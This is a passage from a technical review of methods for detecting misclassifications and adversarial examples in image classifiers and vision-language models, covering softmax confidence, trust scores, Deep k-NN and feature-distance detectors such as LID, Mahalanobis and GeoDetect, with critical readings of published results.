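The transformer's figures depend on how precisely the computer stores the probabilities. If the logit for one CIFAR-10 class is 20 higher than each of the others, the other nine classes have a combined probability of about 0.00000002. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, the confidence rounds to exactly 1, and many images tie for the highest score. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, this rounding affected 82% of images and cut the AUROC from 0.949 to 0.859. Another score that avoids the softmax could appear nine points better than MSP for this reason alone. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* recommends computing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic or scaling the logits down first.

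### Why later scores seldom beat it

The same paper introduced FD-Shifts, a benchmark of scores from four research fields whose methods had rarely been compared. Jaeger, Lüth and their co-authors used six image collections to test the scores on ordinary images, corrupted images, unfamiliar subclasses and new classes. No published score beat the softmax baseline (MSP) across all these conditions. For the convolutional network on CIFAR-100, the AURC (times 1,000, lower is better) was 70.2 for MSP, 77.0 for entropy and 87.6 for the largest logit. It was 72.7 for ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate the true confidence.

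Averaging the softmax over 50 passes, switching off a random part of the network each time, lowered the figure to 67.0. This variant was often the best on ordinary test images, but it is slower and can fail badly under a distribution shift. With the transformer, for example, it raised the AURC on one shifted set of medical images from 62.5 to 304. Scores designed for out-of-distribution detection did best only on new classes, mainly those very unlike the training images.

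More recent results are similar. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared MSP with 19 other scores on ImageNet classifiers. Averaged over 77 shifted test sets, one vision transformer had an AUROC of 0.854 with MSP, 0.851 with DOCTOR and 0.802 with the largest logit. They improved on MSP by adding information from the features that MSP discards, but only by 0.001 for this network. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, tested four datasets of video clips, and on each the AUROCs of MSP, entropy and DOCTOR were within 0.006 of one another. MSP is also strong on classifiers with a separate output trained for rejection, according to *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026).

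Part of the explanation is that entropy and DOCTOR are computed from the same few probabilities as MSP and nearly always rank predictions in the same order. Where the orders differ, MSP's is better under Chow's rule, to the extent that the probabilities are accurate. The largest logit does worse because it depends on the overall size of the logits as well as the gaps between them. Logits of 10, 9.5 and 0 give a confidence of only 0.62, while logits of 5, 0 and 0 give 0.99, yet the largest logit ranks the first prediction higher despite the near tie between its top two classes. Overall size may still help to recognise unfamiliar images.

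The gains reported for DOCTOR and Rel-U are also smaller than they first appear. Using only the output probabilities, Granese and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.940 for DOCTOR and 0.938 for MSP on CIFAR-10. DOCTOR reached 0.952 only after they nudged each image in a direction given by the gradient, which requires access to the network. A second version of DOCTOR applies a threshold to (1 − MSP)/MSP, which ranks images exactly as MSP does. Its AUROC should therefore match that of MSP, but it is 0.685 in the same test. The difference must come from the calculation, perhaps from the choice of thresholds.

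Dadalto and colleagues found similar AUROCs for all the methods they compared, but a lower FPR95 for DOCTOR and Rel-U than for MSP. FPR95 is the share of wrong predictions accepted when 95% of correct ones are accepted. For a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, it was 25.8% with MSP, 14.3% with DOCTOR and 14.1% with Rel-U. However, they tuned the temperature and a small perturbation of the image for DOCTOR and Rel-U but not for MSP. MSP with both adjustments, which is called ODIN, had an FPR95 of 19.4%. In a separate test without the adjustments, DOCTOR had 24.3% and Rel-U 26.2%, about the same as plain MSP.

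The learned matrix clearly helped with one badly calibrated ImageNet classifier, where the FPR95 was 51.7% with Rel-U and 76.0% with DOCTOR. Temperature scaling lowered DOCTOR's FPR95 to 55.4%, which removed most of the gap.

### Training a classifier whose confidence ranks better

Another option is to keep MSP as the score and change the classifier. Zhu and colleagues found that outlier exposure made mispredictions harder to detect. This method adds unrelated images to the training set and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. On CIFAR-10, it raised the FPR95 of a WideResNet from 30.2% to 38.8%. The training lowered confidence on correct predictions as well, so their scores were closer to those of the errors.

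Their alternative, OpenMix, adds an extra "reject" class and blends each outlier with a training image. A blend of 70% cat photograph and 30% outlier gets the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 reject. These blends lie between the classes and the unfamiliar images, in regions of the feature space that ordinary training hardly covers, and training on them lowers the network's confidence there. At test time, OpenMix ignores the extra class and uses MSP over the original ones.

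With the WideResNet, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.931 to 0.948 and the FPR95 fell to 22.1%. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose only from 0.885 to 0.891. Both parts of the method matter. For a ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.901 with the baseline, 0.912 with the reject class but no blending, 0.871 with blending but equal probabilities in place of the reject class, and 0.921 with the full method.

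Dadalto and colleagues got the opposite result when they tested MSP on networks trained with OpenMix. Compared with ordinary training, OpenMix raised the FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 25.8% to 40.4% for a ResNet-34, and the FPR95 also rose for a DenseNet. Accuracy fell in three of their four comparisons but rose in all six by Zhu and colleagues, so the training runs evidently differed in some important way. The benefit of OpenMix may therefore depend on details of the training.

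Liu and colleagues extend the approach to classifiers that combine several kinds of input, such as video and optical flow (the motion of each pixel between frames). They noticed that the combined prediction is sometimes less confident than a prediction from one input alone, and that this happens more often when the combined prediction is wrong. Their method, adaptive confidence regularization, penalises such drops during training:

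loss = ½ [max(0, c_1 − c) + max(0, c_2 − c)]

Here c is the combined confidence, and c_1 and c_2 are the confidences from each input alone. If video alone gives 0.9, optical flow alone gives 0.6 and the combination gives 0.7, the penalty is ½ (0.2 + 0) = 0.1. Raising the combined confidence would reduce the penalty but could hide a sign of error. The network can also reduce the penalty by lowering the confidence from video alone, which is what Liu and colleagues hope will happen when the two inputs conflict.

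They also create artificial failures by swapping some video features with optical-flow features, and shift the label towards an extra outlier class in proportion to the number of features swapped. This is similar to OpenMix but uses no outside images. Compared with the best earlier methods, the full system improved AUROC by at most 1.63% and FPR95 by at most 15.45%.

### Confident errors on natural inputs

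MSP is worse at ranking errors when the images differ from the training data. For a ResNet110 tested by Zhu and colleagues, MSP's AUROC was 0.901 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and averaged 0.733 on the most heavily corrupted ones. OpenMix raised that average to 0.804.

A confidence score that works well overall may still do little to separate right from wrong predictions among those with similar scores. Srinivasan and Nordström (2026), in *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, tested VGGT, a model that reconstructs 3D scenes and camera positions from photographs, on 903 difficult pairs of photographs. They counted a failure when the predicted cameras missed hand-marked points by a median of more than 50 pixels. VGGT failed on 35% of pairs, and its confidence predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.797.

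They then sorted the pairs into four equal groups by confidence. The failure rate fell from 64% in the least confident group to 6% in the most confident, but within the groups the AUROC was only 0.47, 0.61, 0.64 and 0.57. Based on the published failure rates, a score giving only the group would have an AUROC of about 0.78, so differences in confidence within a group add almost nothing.

Part of this drop is expected because each group contains pairs with similar confidence by design, so even a perfectly calibrated score would separate them poorly. The stronger evidence is that a linear classifier trained on VGGT's features did much better on the same pairs, with an AUROC of 0.935 overall and between 0.82 and 0.92 within the groups. Among the half of the pairs that this classifier rated least likely to fail, 3.8% were failures, compared with 12.4% among the half with the highest VGGT confidence.

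VGGT's confidence scores apply to individual 3D points, while the failures concern the cameras. The scores are also not softmax probabilities. The result shows that a model's features can contain evidence of error that its confidence scores omit, but because of these differences, the size of the gap may differ for image classifiers.

*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan J, 2026) makes a more sweeping claim, that internal signals reveal failures that output-based methods cannot detect. Its detector analyses a network's internal values at five depths with signal-processing methods, then uses a second network trained to predict errors. On the natural errors of a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94% accuracy, the detector had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.505 for MSP and between 0.327 and 0.557 for six other baselines.

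The baseline is hard to reconcile with other measurements. The MSP results in the table above are between 0.90 and 0.95 for networks with 94 to 99% accuracy on the same dataset. Rounding is an unlikely explanation, because the convolutional network in FD-Shifts still had an AUROC of 0.920 with 16-bit arithmetic. Something unusual about the classifier, the selection of images or the calculation probably weakened the baselines, so the reported advantage of 25 to 30 points is not good evidence for the new method.

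The detector's own results also varied widely. Three training runs gave AUROCs of 0.500, 0.909 and 0.962. Their mean is lower than ordinary MSP results, and only the best run exceeds them. The evidence for the proposed mechanism is also weak. "Spectral drift", the change in frequency content from one layer to the next, averaged 6.99 for errors and 6.86 for correct predictions, with a spread of about 1 in each group. If both groups are roughly normally distributed, drift alone would distinguish errors from correct predictions with an AUROC of about 0.54. Removing the part of the detector that measures these frequencies raised its AUROC from 0.909 to 0.958, although Arunan J warns that the two versions trained for different lengths of time.

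### Why attacks split in two

Natural errors tend to have lower confidence because many occur where two classes have similar logits. An attacker, however, can choose how far apart to push the logits. Suppose only cat and dog matter, the true label is cat, and m is the dog logit minus the cat logit. The softmax then gives dog a probability of 1/(1 + e^−m). Many attacks maximise the negative log probability of the true label, which here is ln(1 + e^m).

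| Dog's lead, m | Prediction | Confidence | Loss | Rejected below 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (original image) | Cat, right | 0.993 | 0.007 | No |
| 0.1 | Dog, wrong | 0.525 | 0.744 | Yes |
| 2 | Dog, wrong | 0.881 | 2.127 | Yes |
| 5 | Dog, wrong | 0.993 | 5.007 | No |
| 13 | Dog, wrong | 0.999998 | 13.000 | No |

Attacks that minimize the change to the image, such as DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner with a margin of zero, stop just past the decision boundary, where the wrong class leads the correct one by perhaps 0.1. The classifier's confidence is split almost evenly between the two classes, say cat and dog, so a confidence threshold catches the error as it would catch a natural near tie.

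An attack that maximises the loss, such as PGD, continues past the decision boundary until it runs out of steps or the perturbation budget prevents further progress. The slope of the loss with respect to m equals the probability on dog. It is 0.007 at the original image, 0.525 just past the boundary and 0.993 at a lead of 5, so increasing the lead raises the loss even faster after the label has changed. At a lead of 13, the wrong prediction has a higher confidence than the original correct one, and a detector based on MSP ranks the attacked image as the safer of the two. The Carlini-Wagner attack with a margin of 5 also reaches a confidence of about 0.993 in this two-class case.

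Switching to another score computed from the probabilities does not help. As one probability approaches 1, entropy and DOCTOR's 1 − g both approach 0. Rel-U is at most 1 − g times its largest weight, so it also approaches 0, whichever classes the matrix marks as easy to confuse. All four scores then indicate that the wrong label is a safe prediction, even if the attacker does not know the detector exists.

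## Trust scores based on nearby training examples

Another group of detectors compares the classifier's prediction with the labels of training images that resemble the input, rather than relying only on the classifier's probabilities. In this literature, *trust* means agreement between the prediction and those labels.

Trust differs from confidence and from typicality, which is closeness to normal data of any class. Suppose a photograph's features lie in the middle of the cat images, but the classifier labels it "dog" with a probability of 0.99. Confidence and typicality are both high, but trust is low. Now suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier receives a picture of a house number. The picture's features may lie far from all the training images but still be much closer to the birds than to any other class. If the classifier predicts "bird", typicality is low but trust is high.

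### Computing the trust score

The best-known measure is the *trust score*, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*. It requires a trained classifier, a set of labelled examples and a way to measure distance, which can use raw pixels or the features from any layer. The calculation has three steps:

1. For every training example, find the smallest radius within which there are k examples of its own class. A large radius means that the example is isolated. In each class, drop the fraction α of examples with the largest radii.
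2. Measure the distance from the input to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class, and the distance to the nearest remaining example of any other class.
3. Divide the distance to the other class by the distance to the predicted class.

A score below 1 means that another class is closer than the predicted one. The first step removes outliers so that one odd example doesn't decide the score. If a photograph of a cat is at distance 3 from the nearest cat in the training set but at distance 1 from an outlying photograph of a dog, the correct prediction "cat" gets a score of 0.33 unless the first step removes the dog photograph.

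Because the score is a ratio, distances of 30 and 60 give the same result as distances of 3 and 6, so the score doesn't measure how typical an input is.

### What the theorem guarantees

Jiang and colleagues relate the trust score to the *Bayes-optimal classifier*, which always picks the most probable label given the input and so has the lowest possible error rate. They prove that, with enough training data and with high probability, a score far enough below 1 means that the prediction differs from the Bayes-optimal one, and a score far enough above 1 means that the two agree. This holds for all inputs and all classifiers at once.

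The most important assumption is that if the distance to one class's dense region is less than 1 − γ times the distance to another's, the nearer class is the more probable one. If γ is 0.1 and we ignore errors in estimating the distances, a score below 0.9 means that some other class is more probable than the predicted class, so the prediction can't be Bayes-optimal. A score above 1/0.9, or about 1.11, means that the predicted class is more probable than every other class. The theorem doesn't cover scores between 0.9 and 1.11.

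The other assumptions ensure that a finite sample can locate the dense regions. Each class must lie mostly on a smooth surface of low dimension d, and the fraction of noise must be smaller than α. The density must also change in a regular way at the edge of the dense region. The bound on the estimation error then depends on d but not on the number of pixels. For n examples, it includes a term proportional to n^(−1/(2d)). Halving that term takes 2^(2d) times as much data, which is about a thousand times for d = 5 and a trillion times for d = 20.

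Jiang and colleagues stress that the theorem only guarantees detecting unreasonable decisions, not errors. If 55% of the images with certain features are cats and 45% are dogs, "cat" is the Bayes-optimal prediction for all of them, even though it is wrong 45% of the time.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee low trust scores for successful attacks, because the Bayes-optimal classifier is optimal for natural images. If an attacker gives an image of a cat the features that dogs normally have, the Bayes-optimal prediction from those features is also "dog", so a high trust score for the wrong label is consistent with the theorem.

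### Tests on natural errors

Jiang and colleagues first tested the score on five small datasets from the public UCI repository, with neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. They fixed k at 10 and chose α by cross-validation. The predictions that the trust score ranked as most suspicious contained a higher share of errors than those ranked as most suspicious by the classifier's confidence. The trust score also performed better than a ratio of the distances to the closest and second-closest classes, which ignores the prediction. Its advantage over confidence shrank when they trained a network for longer and the network's accuracy rose.

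The trust score had little or no advantage on image data. The four networks had accuracies of 99.07% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 95.45% on SVHN (house numbers), 93.56% on CIFAR-10 and 70.48% on CIFAR-100. Jiang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 result "essentially a negative result". They didn't remove isolated examples for these tests, having found that it didn't help.

They measured distance in three ways: with the logits, with the 128 or 512 features of the layer before them, and with those features compressed to 20 numbers. The choice made little difference, although they report elsewhere in the paper that later layers generally work better.

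Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, the paper that introduced ConfidNet. For a small network on MNIST, the trust score lowered the FPR95 from 14.9% to 12.3% compared with confidence, and raised the area under the precision-recall curve for errors from 37.7% to 52.2%. Its performance dropped on more complex images. The researchers suggest this is because distances become less meaningful in spaces with many dimensions.

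For two images of random noise, each with 3,072 independent values, the standard deviation of the distance between them is only about 1% of the mean. Every class is then about equally far away, so the trust score is close to 1 whatever the prediction. With 20 values, the standard deviation is about 13% of the mean. Real images are far more structured, so the problem is milder for them.

### Learning how to use the neighbours

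The trust score uses one distance per class and a fixed formula. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces the formula with a small trained network. Its method, NeighborAgg, finds the K nearest training examples in each class and converts each distance into a similarity, exp(−distance). With ten classes and K = 10, this gives 100 similarities. The network combines them with the classifier's probabilities and outputs a new probability for each class. The score is the new probability of the label the classifier originally predicted.

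Xiong and colleagues train this network on validation images to predict the true label, so NeighborAgg is in effect a second classifier that checks the first. They compared its AUROC on natural errors with those of confidence, the trust score and the Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis score measures how typical an image is by its distance to the closest class, whether or not the classifier predicted that class.

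| Dataset | Confidence | Trust score | Mahalanobis | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.905 | 0.964 | 0.759 | 0.964 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.599 | 0.915 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.837 | 0.870 | 0.557 | 0.875 |

Typicality is clearly a poor way to detect natural errors here, while agreement with the neighbours helps on two of the three datasets. But the gains over confidence probably depend on weak classifiers. The confidence AUROC of 0.837 on CIFAR-10 is well below the usual range for accurate networks. A score that is barely better than guessing has a precision-recall area close to the error rate, and the Mahalanobis score's area on CIFAR-10 was 23%, which suggests that the classifier was only about 80% accurate. NeighborAgg's lead over the trust score on CIFAR-10 is also smaller than NeighborAgg's variation between runs, which was about one point.

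On tabular data, NeighborAgg had a clearer advantage, but the plain trust score did worse than the 2018 results suggest. Xiong and colleagues tested three kinds of classifier on each of three UCI datasets, and confidence had a higher AUROC than the trust score in six of the nine cases. On a letter-recognition dataset, the trust score had the higher AUROC for logistic regression (0.958 versus 0.853) but the lower one for a random forest (0.910 versus 0.939). Logistic regression can draw only straight boundaries between classes, so the neighbours probably add more to it than to a random forest, which already follows local patterns. On a dataset of credit-card defaults, the trust score had the lower AUROC for all three classifiers.

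Neighbours and the classifier's probabilities seem to work best together. On seven tabular datasets, NeighborAgg beat versions of itself that used only one of the two. On one dataset, the weights it learned for neighbours and for probabilities had a correlation of −0.90 across classes, so it tended to rely more on the classifier for classes where it relied less on the neighbours.

### What an attack does to the distances

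In a hypothetical example, a cat image lies at distance 3 from the nearest training cat and at distance 6 from the nearest dog, the closest other class.

| Case | Distance to cats | Distance to dogs | Prediction | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 3 | 6 | Cat, right | 2 |
| Attack flips the label, distances unchanged | 3 | 6 | Dog, wrong | 0.5 |
| Attack moves the features halfway | 4.5 | 4.5 | Dog, wrong | 1 |
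| Attack moves the features close to the dogs | 6 | 3 | Dog, wrong | 2 |

In the second row, the label changes but the neighbours do not, so the score falls from 2 to 0.5 and the error can be detected. Nearly the same thing happens when the distances are measured between pixels. L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 are usually limited to a change of length 0.5, which can alter each distance by at most 0.5. The cats are then at most 3.5 away and the dogs at least 5.5, so the score for "dog" cannot exceed 0.64. The score stays below 1 for any change shorter than 1.5, half the difference between the two original distances.

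This protection is of limited use, because pixel distance is a poor guide to what an image shows. A cat on a lawn may be closer in pixels to a dog on a lawn than to a cat on a sofa. Features separate the classes better, but a tiny change in the pixels can change them a lot. An attack that changes the label must change the last-layer features, because the network computes the label from them. If the attack stops at the decision boundary, the features may lie between the two classes, as in the third row. If it continues past the boundary, the features can end up among those of dogs, as in the last row, where the wrong prediction has as high a trust score as the original correct one.

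### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) check an input's nearest training examples at every layer. They reason that a misclassified image starts out in the correct class, so some layer must move it towards the wrong one. If the neighbours' labels change from one layer to the next, this may indicate an error. They propose the method for detecting both adversarial examples and mispredictions, and interpret a lack of support from the training data as a sign that an input is ambiguous or adversarial.

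The method stores the output of every layer for every training image. For a new image, it finds the 75 nearest training images at each layer. The *nonconformity* of a possible label is the number of these neighbours, counted over all layers, that have a different label.

To judge whether a count is unusually high, the method compares it with the counts for a calibration set of labelled images that the network didn't train on. The share of calibration images with an equal or higher count is the label's p-value. The method predicts the label with the largest p-value, and that p-value is the prediction's *credibility*. Suppose an image has 300 neighbours across the network's four layers, and 60 of them are not cats. If 75 of 750 calibration images have a count of 60 or more, the p-value for "cat" is 0.10.

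Unlike the trust score, Deep k-NN can replace the network's label with its own. Papernot and McDaniel compared its accuracy with the network's on digits, house numbers and traffic signs (the GTSRB dataset). Each cell gives the network's accuracy, then Deep k-NN's.

| Dataset | Unaltered images | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2%, 99.1% | 27.1%, 54.9% | 0.7%, 16.8% | 0.7%, 94.4% |
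| SVHN | 90.6%, 90.9% | 9.3%, 28.6% | 4.7%, 17.9% | 4.7%, 80.5% |
| GTSRB | 93.4%, 93.6% | 12.3%, 22.3% | 6.5%, 13.6% | 3.0%, 74.5% |

The attacks targeted only the network. Deep k-NN recovered most of the correct labels after the Carlini-Wagner attack, which here stopped just past the decision boundary. In the early layers, many of the neighbours of these adversarial examples still belonged to the true class. BIM pushes inputs further past the boundary, and Deep k-NN recovered few of their correct labels.

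When Deep k-NN gets the label wrong, its credibility should be low. Papernot and McDaniel report a credibility below 0.5 for most attacked images, whereas the network was often more than 90% confident in the wrong label after FGSM and BIM attacks. But this comparison makes credibility look better than it is, because credibility is a p-value rather than a probability of being right. For natural images, the p-value of the true label is spread between 0 and 1, so rejecting every image with a credibility below 0.5 could discard up to about half of the natural ones.

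The same caution applies to the results on unfamiliar images. When the digit classifier received letters, mean credibility was 6% and mean confidence was 33%. When a house-number classifier received CIFAR-10 images, mean credibility was 15% and mean confidence was 52%. Comparing credibility and confidence as detectors would require the share of bad inputs that each catches at the same false alarm rate.

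Papernot and McDaniel also looked for test images where Deep k-NN gave high credibility to a label other than the official one. They found several digits and house numbers whose official label was wrong or ambiguous, so some apparent mispredictions are errors in the dataset.

### Later tests and uses

*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) compares the trust score and Deep k-NN with a new detector, JTLA, that also uses neighbours at every layer. Deep k-NN counts only how many neighbours have a different label from the one being tested, but JTLA also uses their classes. For an image predicted to be a cat, 15 dogs among its 75 neighbours may be normal, but 15 ships would be strange. JTLA measures how unusual the class counts are for the predicted class and for each alternative. Its score is high when the counts are unusual for the predicted class but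 normal for another.

This design is based on the hypothesis that an attacked cat labeled "dog" should still look like a normal cat, but not like the images that the classifier normally labels "dog". A natural error should look fairly normal for both classes, and so get a medium score. The experiments tested the score on attacks and out-of-distribution images. JTLA beat the other detectors in almost all the attack tests, while Deep k-NN did well in some and failed in others. On out-of-distribution images, JTLA beat both Deep k-NN and the trust score in every test.

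Deep k-NN checks every layer, but Wang, Chen and Hero (2021) found in *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors* that its trade-off between robustness and accuracy grows sharply in deeper layers. They reduced the trade-off by using an adversarially trained network and adding perturbed images to the pool of neighbours. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) report in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* that an attack targeting the neighbours cut the original method's accuracy on MNIST from 98.83% to 17.44%, and that credibility scores couldn't be used to detect the attack without a significant loss of accuracy on clean images.

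Searching for neighbours also takes time and memory. Corbière and colleagues applied the trust score to road scenes in which a network labels every pixel. Each training pixel was a possible neighbour, so they had to use a small random sample. Approximate search makes larger collections practical. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) describes a system that searches more than a billion images using the features of ImageNet classifiers. The system averages the neighbours' softmax probabilities instead of counting their labels.

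Neighbour distances are still in use. CANARY, a method Shin and Kim published in 2026, includes a distance to the nearest neighbours in each class.

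## Distance from normal features

Most adversarial detectors rely on the idea that a perturbed image leaves the region of feature space that normal images occupy. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) explains the reasoning. Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Researchers often think of this part as a thin, curved surface, the *data manifold*, along which an image of one thing can gradually become an image of another. An adversarial perturbation changes the predicted label but not what the image shows, so Feinman and colleagues assume that it pushes the image off the surface.

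An adversarial image is easy to detect if it lies far from the training images of the predicted class. Distance helps little if the image lies close to them, either in a low-probability pocket or near the decision boundary. Near the boundary, the classifier's uncertainty may still reveal the attack, so Feinman and colleagues used both distance and uncertainty.

### Four measures

Each measure compares z, the features of the new image, with the features of clean images. Kernel density, which Feinman and colleagues used, counts the training images of the predicted class and gives closer ones more weight:

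density = average of exp(−‖z − z_i‖² / σ²) over the training images i of the predicted class

A training image at distance σ contributes 0.37, one at 2σ contributes 0.018, and one at 3σ contributes 0.0001. If σ is too small, nearly every new image looks isolated. If it is too large, the estimate smooths over the gaps that the detector needs to find.

The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) distance is simpler. Its score is the average of the distances r_1, …, r_k from z to its k nearest clean images, regardless of class.

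Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which Ma and colleagues applied to adversarial detection in 2018, uses the same distances differently:

LID = −1 / [average of ln(r_j / r_k) over j = 1, …, k]

Doubling the radius of a circle on a flat sheet of evenly spread points quadruples the number of points inside it, while doubling the radius of a sphere in a solid block multiplies the number by eight. How fast the count grows with the radius therefore indicates the dimension of the data around a point. A point off the sheet has no very close neighbours and many at nearly the same distance, so the count rises steeply and the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is high.

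| Distances to the four nearest images | k-NN distance | LID |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.50 | 1.7 |
| 3, 3.5, 3.8, 4 | 3.58 | 8.5 |
| 6, 7, 7.6, 8 | 7.15 | 8.5 |

Doubling every distance doubles the k-NN score but leaves LID unchanged, because LID depends only on ratios.

The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how much normal features vary in each direction:

distance = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

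Here μ is the mean of the clean features and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how features vary together. Lee and colleagues introduced this measure to adversarial detection in 2018. They computed a mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all classes, and used the distance to the nearest class mean.

Suppose two features have a mean of (5, 5), a variance of 5 each, and a covariance of 4, so they usually rise and fall together. The inverse of Σ is 1/9 times the matrix with rows (5, −4) and (−4, 5). Image A has features (8, 8), which differ from the mean by (3, 3). Its squared distance is (5·9 − 8·9 + 5·9)/9 = 2, so its distance is 1.41. Image B has features (8, 2), which differ from the mean by (3, −3). Its squared distance is (5·9 + 8·9 + 5·9)/9 = 18, so its distance is 4.24. Both images are 4.24 from the mean by ordinary distance, but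 A lies in a direction in which normal images vary a lot, while B has one high and one low feature, which is rare.

### Which detectors need attacked images

A defender can compute density, k-NN distance and Mahalanobis distance using only clean images, and can set the threshold by choosing a false alarm rate on those images. A detector that combines several scores, such as LID at every layer, also needs attacked images to learn how much weight to give each score. According to Aldahdooh and colleagues, earlier reviews call detectors that train on attacked images supervised and the others unsupervised.

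Feinman and colleagues used density alone with a threshold, but they obtained their main results by combining it with a measure of uncertainty. They ran each image through the network 50 times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measured how much the output varied. They then trained a logistic regression on clean and attacked images to weight the two scores. The CIFAR-10 results below are for a network with 82.6% accuracy. The second and third columns compare each attacked image with its original.

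| Attack | Density fell | Uncertainty rose | AUROC, both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 70.1% | 74.7% | 0.72 |
| BIM, stopped at the boundary | 76.4% | 83.4% | 0.81 |
| BIM, continued past the boundary | 98.8% | 4.0% | 0.95 |
| Carlini-Wagner, few pixels | 92.4% | 92.9% | 0.92 |

When BIM continued past the decision boundary, uncertainty rose for only 4% of images, but density fell for almost all. Density therefore detected the kind of attack that confidence scores miss. The test counted images with random noise as clean.

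Feinman and colleagues' two scores are oblivious to the attack algorithm, but their logistic regression is not, because it was trained on the same attacks it was tested on. They still describe their method as oblivious, and they criticise Metzen's trained detector for depending on the attacks used in training, since nobody knows how much of the range of possible attacks its training samples cover.

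Density-based detection can miss even attacks that were not designed to evade it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reports that the method detected Carlini-Wagner images on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. Feinman and colleagues had tested a version of this attack that makes large changes to a few pixels, with an average L2 change of 2.70, more than five times the usual budget. This may explain part of the disagreement.

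### Pretrained vision-language models

Recent work applies the same four measures to vision-language models. CLIP, the best known of these, has one network for images and another for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar feature vectors, or *embeddings*. It can classify an image without further training by comparing the image's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat".

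*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that such embeddings vary a lot in a few directions and little in the rest, more so than the features of an ordinary ImageNet classifier. For CLIP, the embeddings of attacked images had more of their energy in the directions where clean embeddings vary little. Reconstructing embeddings from the ten main directions of clean data also gave a larger error for attacked images.

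They also present a theorem that if clean embeddings lie within a distance α of the data manifold and an attacked one lies more than 3α away from it, the attacked embedding is farther on average from a random clean embedding than a clean one is. The condition is not enough for this conclusion. Suppose clean embeddings lie evenly along a line from 0 to 10, so that α is zero. An embedding at the end of the line is 5 away from the others on average. An attacked embedding 1 above the middle of the line meets the condition, but its average distance is only 2.8. The case for GeoDetect therefore depends mainly on its measurements.

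The detector compares each image with a random batch of 64 or 128 clean ones. The k-NN, density and Mahalanobis versions use a single score from the image network. The LID version trains a logistic regression on scores from many layers, using equal numbers of clean and attacked images. The baseline, MCM, applies a softmax to the similarities between the image and the class phrases and takes the largest value. It is in effect MSP for CLIP.

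The attacks had an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Some targeted the image embedding, and others targeted the output of a further network that fuses image and text, which ALBEF has but CLIP does not. The table gives AUROCs for CLIP with a ResNet-50 image network and for ALBEF.

| Model and dataset | Target of the attack | MCM | Density | LID | Mahalanobis | k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | Image embedding | 0.655 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
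| CLIP, ImageNet | Image embedding | 0.861 | 0.987 | 0.993 | 0.966 | 0.997 |
| ALBEF, ImageNet | Image embedding | 0.922 | 0.968 | 0.919 | 0.999 | 0.986 |
| ALBEF, ImageNet | Fused embedding | 0.630 | 0.668 | 0.788 | 0.814 | 0.519 |

Every attack is in effect unseen for density, Mahalanobis and k-NN, because they are fitted without attacked images and AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. The LID figures are for attacks seen in training. Distance detects attacks almost perfectly when they move the embedding that the detector measures. When the attack targets the fused embedding, k-NN distance in the image network performs close to chance on ImageNet. Its AUROC was only 0.33 in a test of image-text retrieval with another fused model, TCL.

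Hasanebrahimi and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew how the detector worked. The attack subtracted a tenth of the detector's score from its objective, which favored staying close to clean images. The researchers used different clean images for the attack and the detection so that the attack couldn't exploit one particular batch. The table gives AUROCs for image attacks on retrieval with the Flickr30k dataset.

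| Model | k-NN, unaware | k-NN, aware | LID, unaware | LID, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| ALBEF | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| TCL | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

On a second dataset, COCO, the detectors scored higher, at 0.68 to 0.74 for k-NN and 0.84 to 0.93 for LID. On Flickr30k, two of the k-NN detectors are no better than guessing, and one LID detector ranks clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones. These Flickr30k results contradict the conclusion of Hasanebrahimi and colleagues that GeoDetect remains robust and reliably separates attacked from clean images on all the models.

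Some of the better results may also be too optimistic. On ALBEF, LID's AUROC against attacks on the fused embedding rose from 0.74 to 0.90 when the attacker knew the detector. A competent attacker would not choose a method that makes detection easier, so 0.74 is the relevant figure. The detector's batch and neighbourhood sizes also differed between the two tests, which could explain part of the rise.

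### Similarity to general text prompts

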